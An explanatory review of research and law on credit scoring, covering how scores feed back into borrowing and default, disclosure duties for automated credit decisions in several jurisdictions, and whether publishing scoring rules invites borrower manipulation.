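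The estimates depend on a small minority of applicants. Seeing an officer who was one standard deviation more lenient raised the chance of taking a loan by only 2.2 percentage points, from an average of 67%. The draft reported more defaults a year later and described the lower score as self-fulfilling, whereas the published version reports that the loan reduced later bank credit but had no effect on repayment. If the published version is right, these borrowers lost access to cheaper credit without having become worse risks, and their lower scores were a mistake. Scores that were already poor did not drop further.

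*Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints* (Garmaise and Natividad, 2017) studies bad credit ratings in Peru that contained no news about the borrower. Peruvian banks must give a customer the worst rating assigned by any bank that holds at least 20% of her debt. Many Peruvians owed money in both soles and dollars. A woman might be behind on a dollar loan that makes up 19% of her debt and up to date on a loan in soles from another bank. If the dollar strengthens, the dollar loan can pass 20% of her debt, and the other bank then has to downgrade her even though she has done nothing new.

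People whom the exchange rate pushed over the threshold for a worse rating borrowed less for the next three years than people who stayed just under it. Banks could have worked out the reason for the downgrade, but they lent less anyway. The downgraded borrowers responded by paying down their most overdue loans, yet they were still more likely to drop out of the consumer credit market. For people who had defaulted with all their lenders, Garmaise and Natividad estimate that the bad rating itself accounted for 25% to 65% of the later fall in borrowing. Some of the fall may reflect people choosing to owe less, but banks also cut these borrowers' unused credit lines, which suggests that lenders were restricting credit.

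*The value of a good credit reputation* examines a Chilean lender that offered some customers in default a clean public record as part of renegotiating their debt. People just above the qualifying amount valued the clean record at about 11% of a month's income. They used their better reputation to borrow more from other banks, and then defaulted more often. So while a bad score can reinforce itself by shutting people out of credit, a good score can lead to default by giving them more credit than they can handle.

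### Deleting part of the record

When governments or credit bureaus remove information from many people's files at once, researchers can see how lenders depend on it. In February 2012, a Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for people who owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in total. The law covered 21% of adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) compares each borrower's predicted default from two random forests, one trained with the deleted records and one without.

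Without the records, people who had defaulted looked safer and people who resembled them but had never defaulted looked riskier. Predicted default rose for 61% of borrowers. The researchers checked how lending to each group changed, relative to people whose predictions stayed the same:

| | Predicted default fell | Predicted default rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average change in predicted default | −29% | +22% |
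| Change in borrowing | about +12% | −6.4% |

Overall, borrowing fell by 3.5%. The median interest rate on small loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from 26% and kept rising. The people harmed by the deletion of default records were mostly honest borrowers with low incomes who resembled defaulters in all the data banks could still see. Three years later, the number of people with a reported default had almost returned to its old level.

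The Chilean study provides strong evidence on how predictions affect lending, but less on whether the resulting changes in lending altered people's chances of default, which would complete the feedback loop.

Other deletions had smaller effects. American credit bureaus stopped reporting medical debts under $500 in April 2023. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) compared people whose debts were just above and just below that amount. The change removed 61% of reported medical collections but had no detectable effect on credit scores, credit limits or repayment over two years, and the estimates ruled out an average score gain of more than about 5.5 points. Credit models performed almost identically with and without medical debt, so lenders lost no information they were using. By contrast, bureaus removed informative court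 and tax records in 2017, and *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that affected people's card limits rose by 6% and their card debt rose just as much.

Stopping app lenders from using a particular feature would change very little if it adds nothing to the others, but if it does add information, removing it would move credit from people it showed to be safe to people it showed to be risky.

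### Tests with simulated responses

Computer scientists who study performative prediction often test their methods on credit data. In recent tests, the features may come from real people, but the researchers choose how those people respond.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) takes borrower records from a 2011 Kaggle competition and changes them by formula to simulate manipulation. Conformal prediction gives each prediction a range meant to contain the true value a chosen share of the time, here 90%. When the ranges were calibrated on the unmanipulated records, that share fell well below 90% as the simulated manipulation grew stronger. A version that retrained as the simulated borrowers responded stayed close to 90%, but only by using much wider ranges. This suggests that when borrowers respond to its forecasts, a lender may have to make them less precise to keep them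 reliable.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) starts with 17 features from a real credit dataset and adds some changes that depend on the lender's rule and some that don't. This is closer to the situation Kiefer and Mayock describe, in which the economy changes as well as the borrowers. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines missing outcomes with decisions that affect repayment, in a population of 100,000 simulated from FICO data. The market in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) is entirely simulated. Its lender sets interest rates based on predicted risk, which changes who borrows but not how likely a borrower with a given score is to default.

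In simulations from *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025), one method reached up to 100% accuracy when predictions had a very strong effect on outcomes, because it learned to predict outcomes that its own predictions had made certain. A lender with a very accurate model might therefore be causing some of the defaults it predicts.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives a simple model of how approval can affect a later score. The score rises if the borrower repays and falls if she defaults, so the expected change depends on her chance of repaying. If repayment adds 10 points and default subtracts 50, a loan raises the score of someone with a 90% chance of repaying by 4 points on average and lowers the score of someone with an 80% chance by 2. The lender may profit from approving the second person but make it harder for her to borrow later.

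Such tests can show whether a method handles a response of a known size and form, but not how large the response is among real borrowers. The economists' comparisons remain the better source for that, though few of them use the term "performative prediction".

### From shared credit files to app lenders

Most of these studies come from countries richer than Kenya because researchers there can follow a person from one lender to another. The Chilean data covered all 5.6 million people who borrowed from a bank. Credit bureaus and regulators also change their rules on known dates and at arbitrary amounts, which gives researchers comparison groups. App lenders' scores are proprietary, and the lender Carlson studied did not want figures for its whole portfolio published. Kenya's bureau files are also incomplete, partly because the central bank barred non-bank digital lenders from the system in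 2020.

A bad record should affect a borrower's access to other loans only where other lenders consult it. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* cites a report that 3.2 million Kenyans had negative listings by 2020, so a default of a few dollars could have shut many people out of bank credit. Those listings would matter less to an app lender that relies on phone data and its own repayment records. The British and Peruvian results are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effects in Kenya, although the effects probably arise in the same way.

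Loops inside a single app also run much faster. At Carlson's lender, the average customer who kept borrowing reached a second loan after four weeks and a tenth after 35 weeks, and the lender could change the limit each time. In Peru, part of the fall in lending appeared only two years after the downgrade. A fast loop lets an app lender correct some errors sooner, but the lender sees repayments before defaults. Early repayments arrive within a couple of weeks, whereas a four-week loan that counts as a default only when it is 90 days overdue takes almost four months from the day it is made. A model refitted every month on finished loans would therefore be trained on too many repayments and too few defaults, at the same time as raised limits were encouraging people to repay now and default later.

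App lenders are also well placed to measure these effects. Carlson's lender changed its upgrade rule four times in about five months without telling customers, which made it possible to separate the effect of a limit from the quality of the borrower. Kenya's deletion of bureau listings for small debts in 2020 could also help show how much a listing affects later borrowing and repayment. Researchers could compare people just above and just below the 1,000-shilling line, as Duarte and colleagues did with the American threshold, though the pandemic and the ban on non-bank lenders began at almost the same time.

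## What the law makes lenders explain

A lender can tell a refused borrower four things: her score, the main reasons for the refusal, the logic of the model (roughly, how her data led to the result) and the model's weights. The Nairobi study disclosed the weights in its transparent condition. None of the laws below requires lenders to do so.

Suppose the vegetable seller applies to a lender that gives 2 points for each mobile money transfer she makes in a month, 5 for each month of borrowing history and 20 for each loan she has repaid on time. With 30 transfers, 12 months and four loans, she has 200 points. The pass mark is 260, so the lender refuses her.

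| | What she might read | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | "200 points" | Only if it came from a credit report | On request |
| Main reasons | "Number of transfers; length of history" | Yes | As part of the explanation |
| Logic | "With 30 more transfers a month, you would have passed" | No | On request |
| Weights | "2 points a transfer, 5 a month, 20 a loan" | No | No, though a court or regulator may see them |

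### United States: reasons without directions

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days. The lender must either state its main reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains.

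The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes an official interpretation of it. Under that interpretation, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It must also name a factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repayment, so a lender that refused someone because of how she lists her contacts would have to say so.

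But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. In the bureau's example, a notice may read "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Most people can guess that a short stay counted against them, but the effect of phone habits is harder to guess. The standard income rule in Nairobi rewarded calls and penalized texts sent, and a notice that read "number of texts sent" would leave a borrower to guess whether to send more or fewer.

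The lender also has some choice about which reasons count as the main ones. The official interpretation accepts several methods, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the two groups look like this:

| | Transfers | History | Repaid loans | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
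| The vegetable seller | 60 | 60 | 80 | 200 |
| Average at the pass mark | 100 | 75 | 85 | 260 |
| Average of all applicants | 65 | 85 | 90 | 240 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on transfers (40 points) when compared with people at the pass mark, but on history (25 points) when compared with all applicants. The lender could lawfully cite either shortfall in its notice. She could improve her transfers by sending money to a cousin and having it sent back, but she can only wait for her history to improve.

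A different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers disclosure of the score itself. According to a Federal Reserve compliance document, a lender that relied on a score from a credit report must disclose the score, its date and the company that supplied it. This requirement usually would not apply to a score that an app lender computes from data on its customers' phones.

Lenders do not have to explain many of their decisions about credit limits. Under Regulation B, a lender that offers $5 to an applicant who asked for $10 does not have to send a notice explaining why if the applicant accepts. A lender that leaves a customer's limit unchanged has to send one only if she applied for an increase. App borrowers face these decisions far more often than outright refusals.

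### What is left of the American guidance on algorithms

The bureau issued two circulars on how these rules apply to machine learning. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms, and that not understanding their own models is no excuse. This would matter to a lender like Branch, whose head found its model opaque.

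Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms if those reasons don't accurately identify why they refused someone. The law firm BH Law PLLC describes one of the circular's examples, in which a model rejected an applicant because of her profession and "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague an explanation.

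Neither circular is in force. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 guidance documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In its notice, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" because it meant to keep reviewing which documents to retain (Venable, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025).

Lenders' duties remain after the withdrawal because the circulars only interpreted them. Under the appendix to Regulation B, in a copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, ticking the closest reason on the form is still not enough if the lender used a different factor. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three amendments the bureau made to the regulation, in force since 21 July: an end to liability for policies that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and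 new limits on special-purpose credit programs. None of them changes the notice requirements, but lenders have less reason than before to expect this bureau to enforce those requirements.

### European Union: an explanation of the logic

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows them, it gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have determined what this means for credit scores.

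The 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA had told an applicant who was refused a loan the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Arthur Cox. Otherwise the bureau could have said that it made no decision, and the bank could have said that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

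*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled how much a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because such an assessment found her not creditworthy. The scoring company explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

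An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored should get the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, the intervals within which different data earned the same value, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information. The CJEU instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible.

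The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. With a linear rule, this can reveal a weight, even though it sounds much milder than publishing the formula. If the vegetable seller knows that she has 200 points, needs 260, and would have passed with 30 more transfers, she can divide 60 by 30 and find that each transfer earns 2 points. With a random forest, she would learn one way to get past the cutoff from her current position, and little about how anyone else could.

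The lender could also have told her that three more loans repaid on time, or another 12 months of history, would have been enough. All three statements are true, and the ruling does not settle which one she should get.

The case also suggests that the law can cover decisions about small sums, since the contract was for 10 euros a month, which is comparable with many app loans. The court did not have to decide a harder question for app lenders, which is whether a credit limit that fails to rise affects a borrower "significantly".

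### Two newer European rules

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gave member states until 20 November 2025 to pass national laws, which they must apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for human intervention, including a review of the result and a clear explanation of the assessment's logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay, and must mention any automated processing and the right to a human assessment. The directive also covers loans under 200 euros, which its predecessor left out, and bars lenders from using data from social networks in the assessment.

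The AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in certain harmful decisions and of the decision's main elements, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right covers a list of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide an explanation, and the consumer organization BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), accepts that the GDPR right takes precedence. Article 86 therefore mostly covers decisions in which a loan officer used a score but didn't rely on it heavily enough for the GDPR right to apply.

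It is unclear when lenders must start giving explanations under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. In 2026 the EU postponed most duties for the category of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the delay covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The amended law also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the law may not require lenders using today's scoring models to give explanations under Article 86 for years. It is also unclear whether refitting a model's weights every month would count as a significant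 change.

### Kenya, India and Brazil

Kenya's 2022 regulations for digital lenders concentrate on licensing, prices, loan terms, debt collection and reporting to credit bureaus. A borrower who wants to know why a lender refused her has to rely mainly on the Data Protection Act of 2019. If a lender makes a decision solely by automated means and it significantly affects her, the lender must notify her in writing, and she can ask it to reconsider or to decide again with a person involved. Regulations from 2021 also require the lender to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The wording is close to the GDPR's, but European rulings on the GDPR don't bind Kenyan courts.

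In India, the Reserve Bank has long told banks, through its fair practices code, to give applicants the main reasons for a rejection in writing, whatever the size of the loan. Many loan apps lend through non-bank finance companies, whose separate code has been less strict on this point. Under the Reserve Bank's 2025 digital lending rules, a lender may raise a borrower's credit limit only at her explicit request, but this rule doesn't require the lender to explain the limit.

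Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions, including those that define their credit profile, and ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures used. Companies may withhold commercial secrets, but the data protection authority may then audit the system for discrimination.

### Secrecy and the gaming argument

Lenders resist explaining more, arguing that a rule stops working once people know it. For this reason, FICO kept secret in 2008 how its new formula limited the effect of rented accounts. American lenders hardly need a legal exception to withhold such details, since they never have to disclose a factor's weight or whether it raises or lowers the score.

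In Europe, lenders have to make this argument as a trade secrecy claim. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known or readily accessible, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. A formula that borrowers could game seems to fit, because publishing it would make it less accurate. The main reasons for a score fit much less well. Kenyan lenders advertise that early repayment raises borrowing limits, so they could hardly call that a secret.

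Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU ruled out this blanket exemption. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the borrower's in each case. Trade secrecy can limit what the borrower learns, but the lender should not refuse to tell her anything at all. A lender worried about borrowers gaming its score would presumably have to show the regulator how much damage a given disclosure would do, which few lenders have measured.

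Some EU laws come closer to an explicit exception to prevent gaming. A 2019 regulation requires online platforms to describe the main factors in their rankings, but doesn't require them to disclose anything that would, with reasonable certainty, let people harm consumers by manipulating search results. The AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk but excludes systems that detect financial fraud from that category. A lender could put its check for circular transfers into a separate fraud model and argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to it. That argument would be weakest against a borrower who moves her own money under her own name, since she has told the lender nothing false. If the check alone led to a refusal, the GDPR right could still apply.

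### Do lenders comply?

Evidence on compliance comes mostly from single cases, and the best documented one is discouraging. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the woman meaningful information, and the decision became final. The company told her nothing more, yet the Vienna authority responsible for enforcement found that it had done enough. The European court ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the first judgment, and the case still had to go back to Vienna, a longer process than most people would pursue over a 10-euro phone contract.

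Enforcement of the AI Act has barely started. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities meant to supervise AI systems. BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines that would push companies to explain their decisions without being asked.

MicroSave reported poor disclosure in Kenya in 2019, before the data protection rules took effect. But in 2026, about four years after a duty to provide meaningful information became law, Kevin Mutiso of the lenders' association was still calling for clear reasons. So the duty has probably changed little about what borrowers read on their phones.

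## Does telling borrowers more increase manipulation?

Lenders that keep their rules secret usually say people would otherwise game them. Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) reports that SCHUFA gave this reason in 2022, when it explained which factors went into its score but did not publish the formula. In March 2026, SCHUFA launched a new score and published the points each factor earns.

The case for secrecy depends on borrowers mostly leaving their behavior alone when they don't know the rule. The Nairobi experiment partly supports secrecy, since moving from a hidden standard rule to a published one raised the error by 23%, or by 9.3% if the published rule was robust. But participants who had to guess the rule also changed their habits, often in the wrong direction. If borrowers are going to respond anyway, a lender may be better off when they respond to the real rule than to a guess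 about it.

### When hiding a rule hurts the lender

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied a lender that uses a strategy-robust rule, designed to stay accurate when borrowers game it, but keeps the rule secret. They call this lender "optimistic" because its rule assumes that borrowers know it exactly, when they have to infer it from what happened to other people. The "price of opacity" is the lender's error when borrowers respond to their guess of the rule, minus its error when they respond to the true rule. If the price is positive, the lender would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

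If customers guess the bar slightly wrong, the lender can lose many creditworthy borrowers. The lender in the earlier example sets its bar at 70 transfers a month to get customers who naturally make at least 50, because people will make up to 20 extra to qualify. This works if customers know the bar. If the lender hides it and customers believe it is 69, those who naturally make 49 to 68 transfers move up to 69, and the lender refuses them all. It loses every creditworthy customer who naturally makes 50 to 69 transfers.

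The lender loses less when customers guess too high. If customers believe the bar is 75, those who would naturally score 55 or more still get in, but they send more transfers than they need to. Only those between 50 and 54 give up.

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as a rule's error rate when it is secret minus its error rate when it is published. They proved that this difference is positive whenever secrecy turns acceptance into refusal for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate. For each of these people, either the acceptance or the refusal is a mistake. Secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the published rule makes, so the new mistakes must outnumber the corrections. When the published rule makes many mistakes, secrecy can reduce the error rate.

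One simulation estimated how much accuracy a lender loses by hiding its scoring rule. It used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, and let borrowers change six features, such as their available credit and the number of credit inquiries on their file. An ordinary model was right 84% of the time when borrowers changed nothing, and the robust rule was about as accurate when it was published. Accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower when each borrower had to infer the rule from a few other people's results, and still about 4 points lower when each had seen 4,096 results, far more than anyone could collect from friends. When borrowers had few results to learn from, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers whom the published rule would have accepted.

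These numbers probably overstate the case against secrecy. The labels were Prosper's own risk scores, so the simulation doesn't show who would have repaid. Simulated borrowers with the same features also found it equally hard to change them, so a lender could undo the effect of gaming by moving the cutoff. In Nairobi, where people differed in how easily they could change their habits, the robust rule's error was 11% higher when participants could see the rule than when it was hidden. The Nairobi rules also paid graded amounts, so someone who fell slightly short lost only a few shillings.

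A lender can also hide its rule without being optimistic. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender that knows how borrowers respond to a hidden rule can train a good one in much the usual way. In the transfers example, a hidden bar at 50 works perfectly if customers don't know that transfers count. It would stop working once they found out, so the lender would need to keep track of what customers believe.

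### Publishing a rule to change what people work on

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, give a different reason to publish. Their model distinguishes features that cause good performance from features that are only correlated with it. Once a firm publishes its rule, people fake the correlated features until these no longer help the firm predict performance. People who want to stand out then have to invest in the causal features, and the firm's predictions can become more accurate than under the secret rule. This holds even if the secret rule gets most of its accuracy from the features people can fake, and even if faking them takes almost no effort. The people being scored are not always better off.

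In an invented example, half of a lender's customers are safe and half are risky. Among the safe ones, 80% list their phone contacts with surnames, compared with 20% of the risky ones, so by secretly scoring this, the lender classifies 80% of customers correctly. When the lender publishes the rule, everyone adds surnames and the feature becomes useless. The lender then offers a larger loan, worth 250 shillings to a customer, to anyone who keeps some savings with it for three months. If safe customers need a benefit worth at least 100 shillings to do this and risky ones need 400, only the safe ones will do it, and the lender will classify every customer correctly.

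Every customer is now worse off by 50 shillings on average. A safe customer used to have an 80% chance of a benefit worth 250 shillings, or 200 on average, and now gets 150, the full 250 minus the 100 it costs to save. A risky customer used to get 50 on average and now gets nothing.

The example depends on saving being easier for safe customers, which is doubtful for app borrowers. Belinda, the security guard, had a regular salary but couldn't leave any of it in the bank, so a savings rule would have grouped her with the risky customers.

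The lender could also have kept both signals by announcing the savings offer without mentioning surnames. The example is therefore a good argument for telling people about features that reflect real improvement, but a weaker one for publishing everything. Kenyan lenders already make a similar partial disclosure when they advertise early repayment. Carnegie Mellon University, where most of the study's authors worked, notes that the model describes a hiring decision and leaves out other reasons for secrecy, such as competition (a rival could copy a published rule).

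Hiring research also gives some reason for caution. *From Opacity to Transparency* argues that explaining an automated assessment may make job candidates less anxious but also encourage them to misrepresent themselves.

### Choosing what to tell

A lender can choose which true information to give borrowers without revealing its full scoring formula. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) examines how to make that choice well. In its model, the lender tells each refused applicant about one set of features that would have got her accepted, and she makes the change if it is worth the effort. The lender can use only a limited number of different explanations and tries to choose the most profitable ones.

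Finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard, but a simple method can approximate it. The lender starts with none and repeatedly adds the one that raises its expected profit most, until it reaches the limit. Because each new explanation adds less as the list grows, this method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result. Requiring some variety in the list spreads the incentive to improve across more kinds of applicant.

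The model rules out gaming by assuming that anyone who acquires a safe borrower's features becomes as safe as that borrower. The vegetable seller could have passed with more transfers, a longer history or more repaid loans. A lender that believed the model's assumption would give whichever explanation brought in the most customers, which would often be the transfers because she can fake those in an afternoon. To choose sensibly, the lender first has to know which features make repayment more likely.

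Harris, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, model a decision-maker who keeps the rule secret and recommends an action. People know that the recommendation serves the decision-maker's interests, and follow it only if they expect to gain. In this model, neither side is worse off on average than with no recommendation, and the decision-maker can be much better off.

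Partial disclosure can help a lender even when it makes manipulation easier. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a lender that releases true but incomplete information to people who already have some idea of the rule. The lender's decisions can become more accurate, because the information also helps qualified people who would otherwise have fallen short of the cutoff. If customers wrongly believe that 69 transfers are enough, telling them otherwise would recover many of the good customers that the lender was losing. But the lender has to know what people believe to work out which facts would help.

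### Who knows the rule, and who can act on it

Even when a lender keeps its scoring rule secret, some people can usually work out part of it. Ghalme and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, a project that collected donated credit reports to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's score. They also used Prosper's social network to simulate what borrowers would infer from their contacts and their contacts' contacts, and found that well-connected borrowers made better guesses. One borrower would have got a loan if she had changed nothing, but all except one of her neighbors in the network had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her credit profile and was turned down. Another could have qualified at a reasonable cost, but she had few connections and wrongly concluded that it would cost too much.

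Publishing the rule removes this inequality in knowledge, but people still differ in their ability to act on it. The worked example with unequal manipulation costs can show which matters more. Suppose that a share *m* of borrowers can shift the feature, and that while the rule is secret only a share *q* of those people know it counts, with everyone else doing nothing. The lender can correct for a shift that everyone makes, so the damage depends on how much borrowers differ. The variance that drives the lender's error is

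- mq(1 − mq) if the rule is secret
- m(1 − m) if the lender publishes it

Publishing the rule reduces the damage if m, the share of borrowers who can shift, is greater than 1/(1 + q), where q is the share of those borrowers who already know the rule. If q is 50%, m must be more than two-thirds. Publishing lowers the lender's lowest achievable error from 0.140 to 0.068 when m is 90%, but raises it from 0.117 to 0.141 when m is 50%.

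A lender has more reason to publish a feature that nearly everyone can change than one that only some borrowers can, which is roughly the opposite of what lenders tend to assume. But if everyone fakes a feature, they all waste effort, and the lender might do better to drop it.

The calculation assumes that knowledge is spread at random. In practice people can buy it, much as Americans paid to be added to strangers' credit cards, and those buyers were probably riskier than average. Secrecy does more harm when riskier people are more likely to have the knowledge. In Nairobi, unexplained differences between people mattered more than technical skills.

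Some people also have more precise control than others. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe school exams in New York where marks used to pile up at the pass mark because teachers raised the marks of students who fell just short. The pile-up disappeared after the state reformed its grading, even though students still wanted to pass. A trader can send exactly as many transfers as a rule requires, but she can't control her number of customers as precisely.

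### Showing borrowers their score

The best field evidence on disclosure is a trial by Homonoff and colleagues with the American student lender Sallie Mae. Messages telling borrowers that their FICO scores were available led to fewer late payments and higher scores. The average effects were small (scores rose by less than one point on a scale from 300 to 850), but they include borrowers who ignored the messages. A survey of some of the borrowers suggests that those who got the messages were less likely to overestimate their score.

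This seems to have been mostly improvement rather than manipulation, because lenders want to predict whether people will pay their existing bills on time. Someone could have made the payment with a credit card and so moved the debt elsewhere, but FICO also counts how heavily people use their cards, so this would have tended to lower their score.

The trial is weaker evidence about app lending. Borrowers learned their scores but not the weights behind them, and the most obvious way to raise a FICO score, paying bills on time, is also a good one. Borrowers would have no such obvious way to raise a score based on their texts. The messages may also have worked simply as reminders that a payment was due, and app lenders already send many of those.

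### Germany publishes the points

SCHUFA has gone further than anyone involved in the FICO trial by making the weights in its new score public, which no law required. The score started on 17 March 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA had planned it for the last quarter of 2025 but postponed it so that more companies could switch first (BIIA, 2025). The new score uses twelve criteria, where the old one used about a hundred (Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). People can add up their points for each criterion to get their score, which ranges from 100 to 999.

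Four of the criteria account for more than half of the possible points:

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment defaults | 100, for a default since settled | 264, for no default |
| Applications for bank accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0, for three or more | 117, for none |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0, if under six months | 81, from 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0, if under three months | 69, from 20 years |

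Knowing these numbers doesn't help much with the last two. Nobody can make a credit card older, though people can avoid closing an old one. Using features that only time can change protects fairly well against manipulation, but it penalizes young people. One 22-year-old complained to a consumer advice center that the score treated ordinary facts about being young as risks.

The applications criterion is easier to influence. One application in the past year earns 82 points and two earn 44, but SCHUFA counts several within 28 days as one. Someone who wants a new account and a new card can score 38 points higher by applying for both within 28 days. This is strictly manipulation, because the timing doesn't affect repayment, but it does little harm. PwC Legal explains that SCHUFA introduced the 28-day rule because the old method penalized people for comparing offers.

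*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv), reviews complaints from March to May 2026. Some people said they felt forced to plan their contracts and changes of provider around the score. A customer who keeps an expensive bank account to protect his points is also manipulating the score, and he ends up slightly less able to repay than if he had switched. The complaints are a selection of striking cases, so they can't show how many people do this.

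Two complaints about SCHUFA scores show that a lender or credit bureau can publish a formula without explaining a person's result. One man said he had more than 300,000 euros at hand and no debts, and couldn't accept his score of 695. Another, writing a day after the launch, couldn't see which factors had lowered his rating or how to raise it. SCHUFA has since offered tools that explain individual scores, but many people may never use them. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood how it worked.

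Borrowers also have less to gain from studying the public score than its publicity suggests. SCHUFA says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25% of the firms that used its older industry scores have moved to the new one. It expects half to have moved by the end of 2026, and the changeover runs until the end of 2028. Hesse reports that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that SCHUFA also runs other models, including a separate mortgage score. Companies can request additional credit data, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), which also reports that SCHUFA rejects the criticism that it lacks transparency. If lenders can use these other scores and data, gaming the public score will achieve less, and honest customers who follow advice based on it may be disappointed.

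Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how Germans have responded. SCHUFA has data on about 68 million people and could calculate the twelve criteria for earlier years. It could check whether applications have started to cluster within 28 days, and whether the number of applications still predicts default as well as it used to. That criterion covers a full year, so the first year of data collected entirely under the new score won't be complete until March 2027. Disclosure is also no longer purely voluntary. Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa* that since 20 November the company has had to reveal what influences its score most.

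### Effects by kind of disclosure

A lender can tell a borrower her score, the main reasons for it, the logic and the weights, but the risk of manipulation doesn't simply rise with each step.

| Disclosure | What the borrower can do with it | Evidence from real people | Where manipulation is most likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Check whether a change in behavior worked | FICO trial: fewer late payments | Scores that update within days |
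| Main reasons | Concentrate on the features named | No lending trial | Features that are cheap to change |
| Logic, given as a change that would have been enough | Make that change | No lending trial | Explanations that name a cheap feature |
| Weights | Find the cheapest way to a better score | Nairobi: higher error, less so with a robust rule; SCHUFA: complaints only | Cheap features with large weights |

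A score that updates quickly can reveal its weights. If the vegetable seller sees 200 points, makes ten extra transfers and then sees 220, she knows that each transfer earns 2 points. When points simply add up, one such test per feature is enough to recover the whole formula. The man with 30 SIM cards needed months because he could see only approvals and refusals, but with a live score on each phone he might have needed days. A lender that wants to show scores without revealing the weights could update the scores monthly or round them into bands, though either would make them less useful to people trying to improve.

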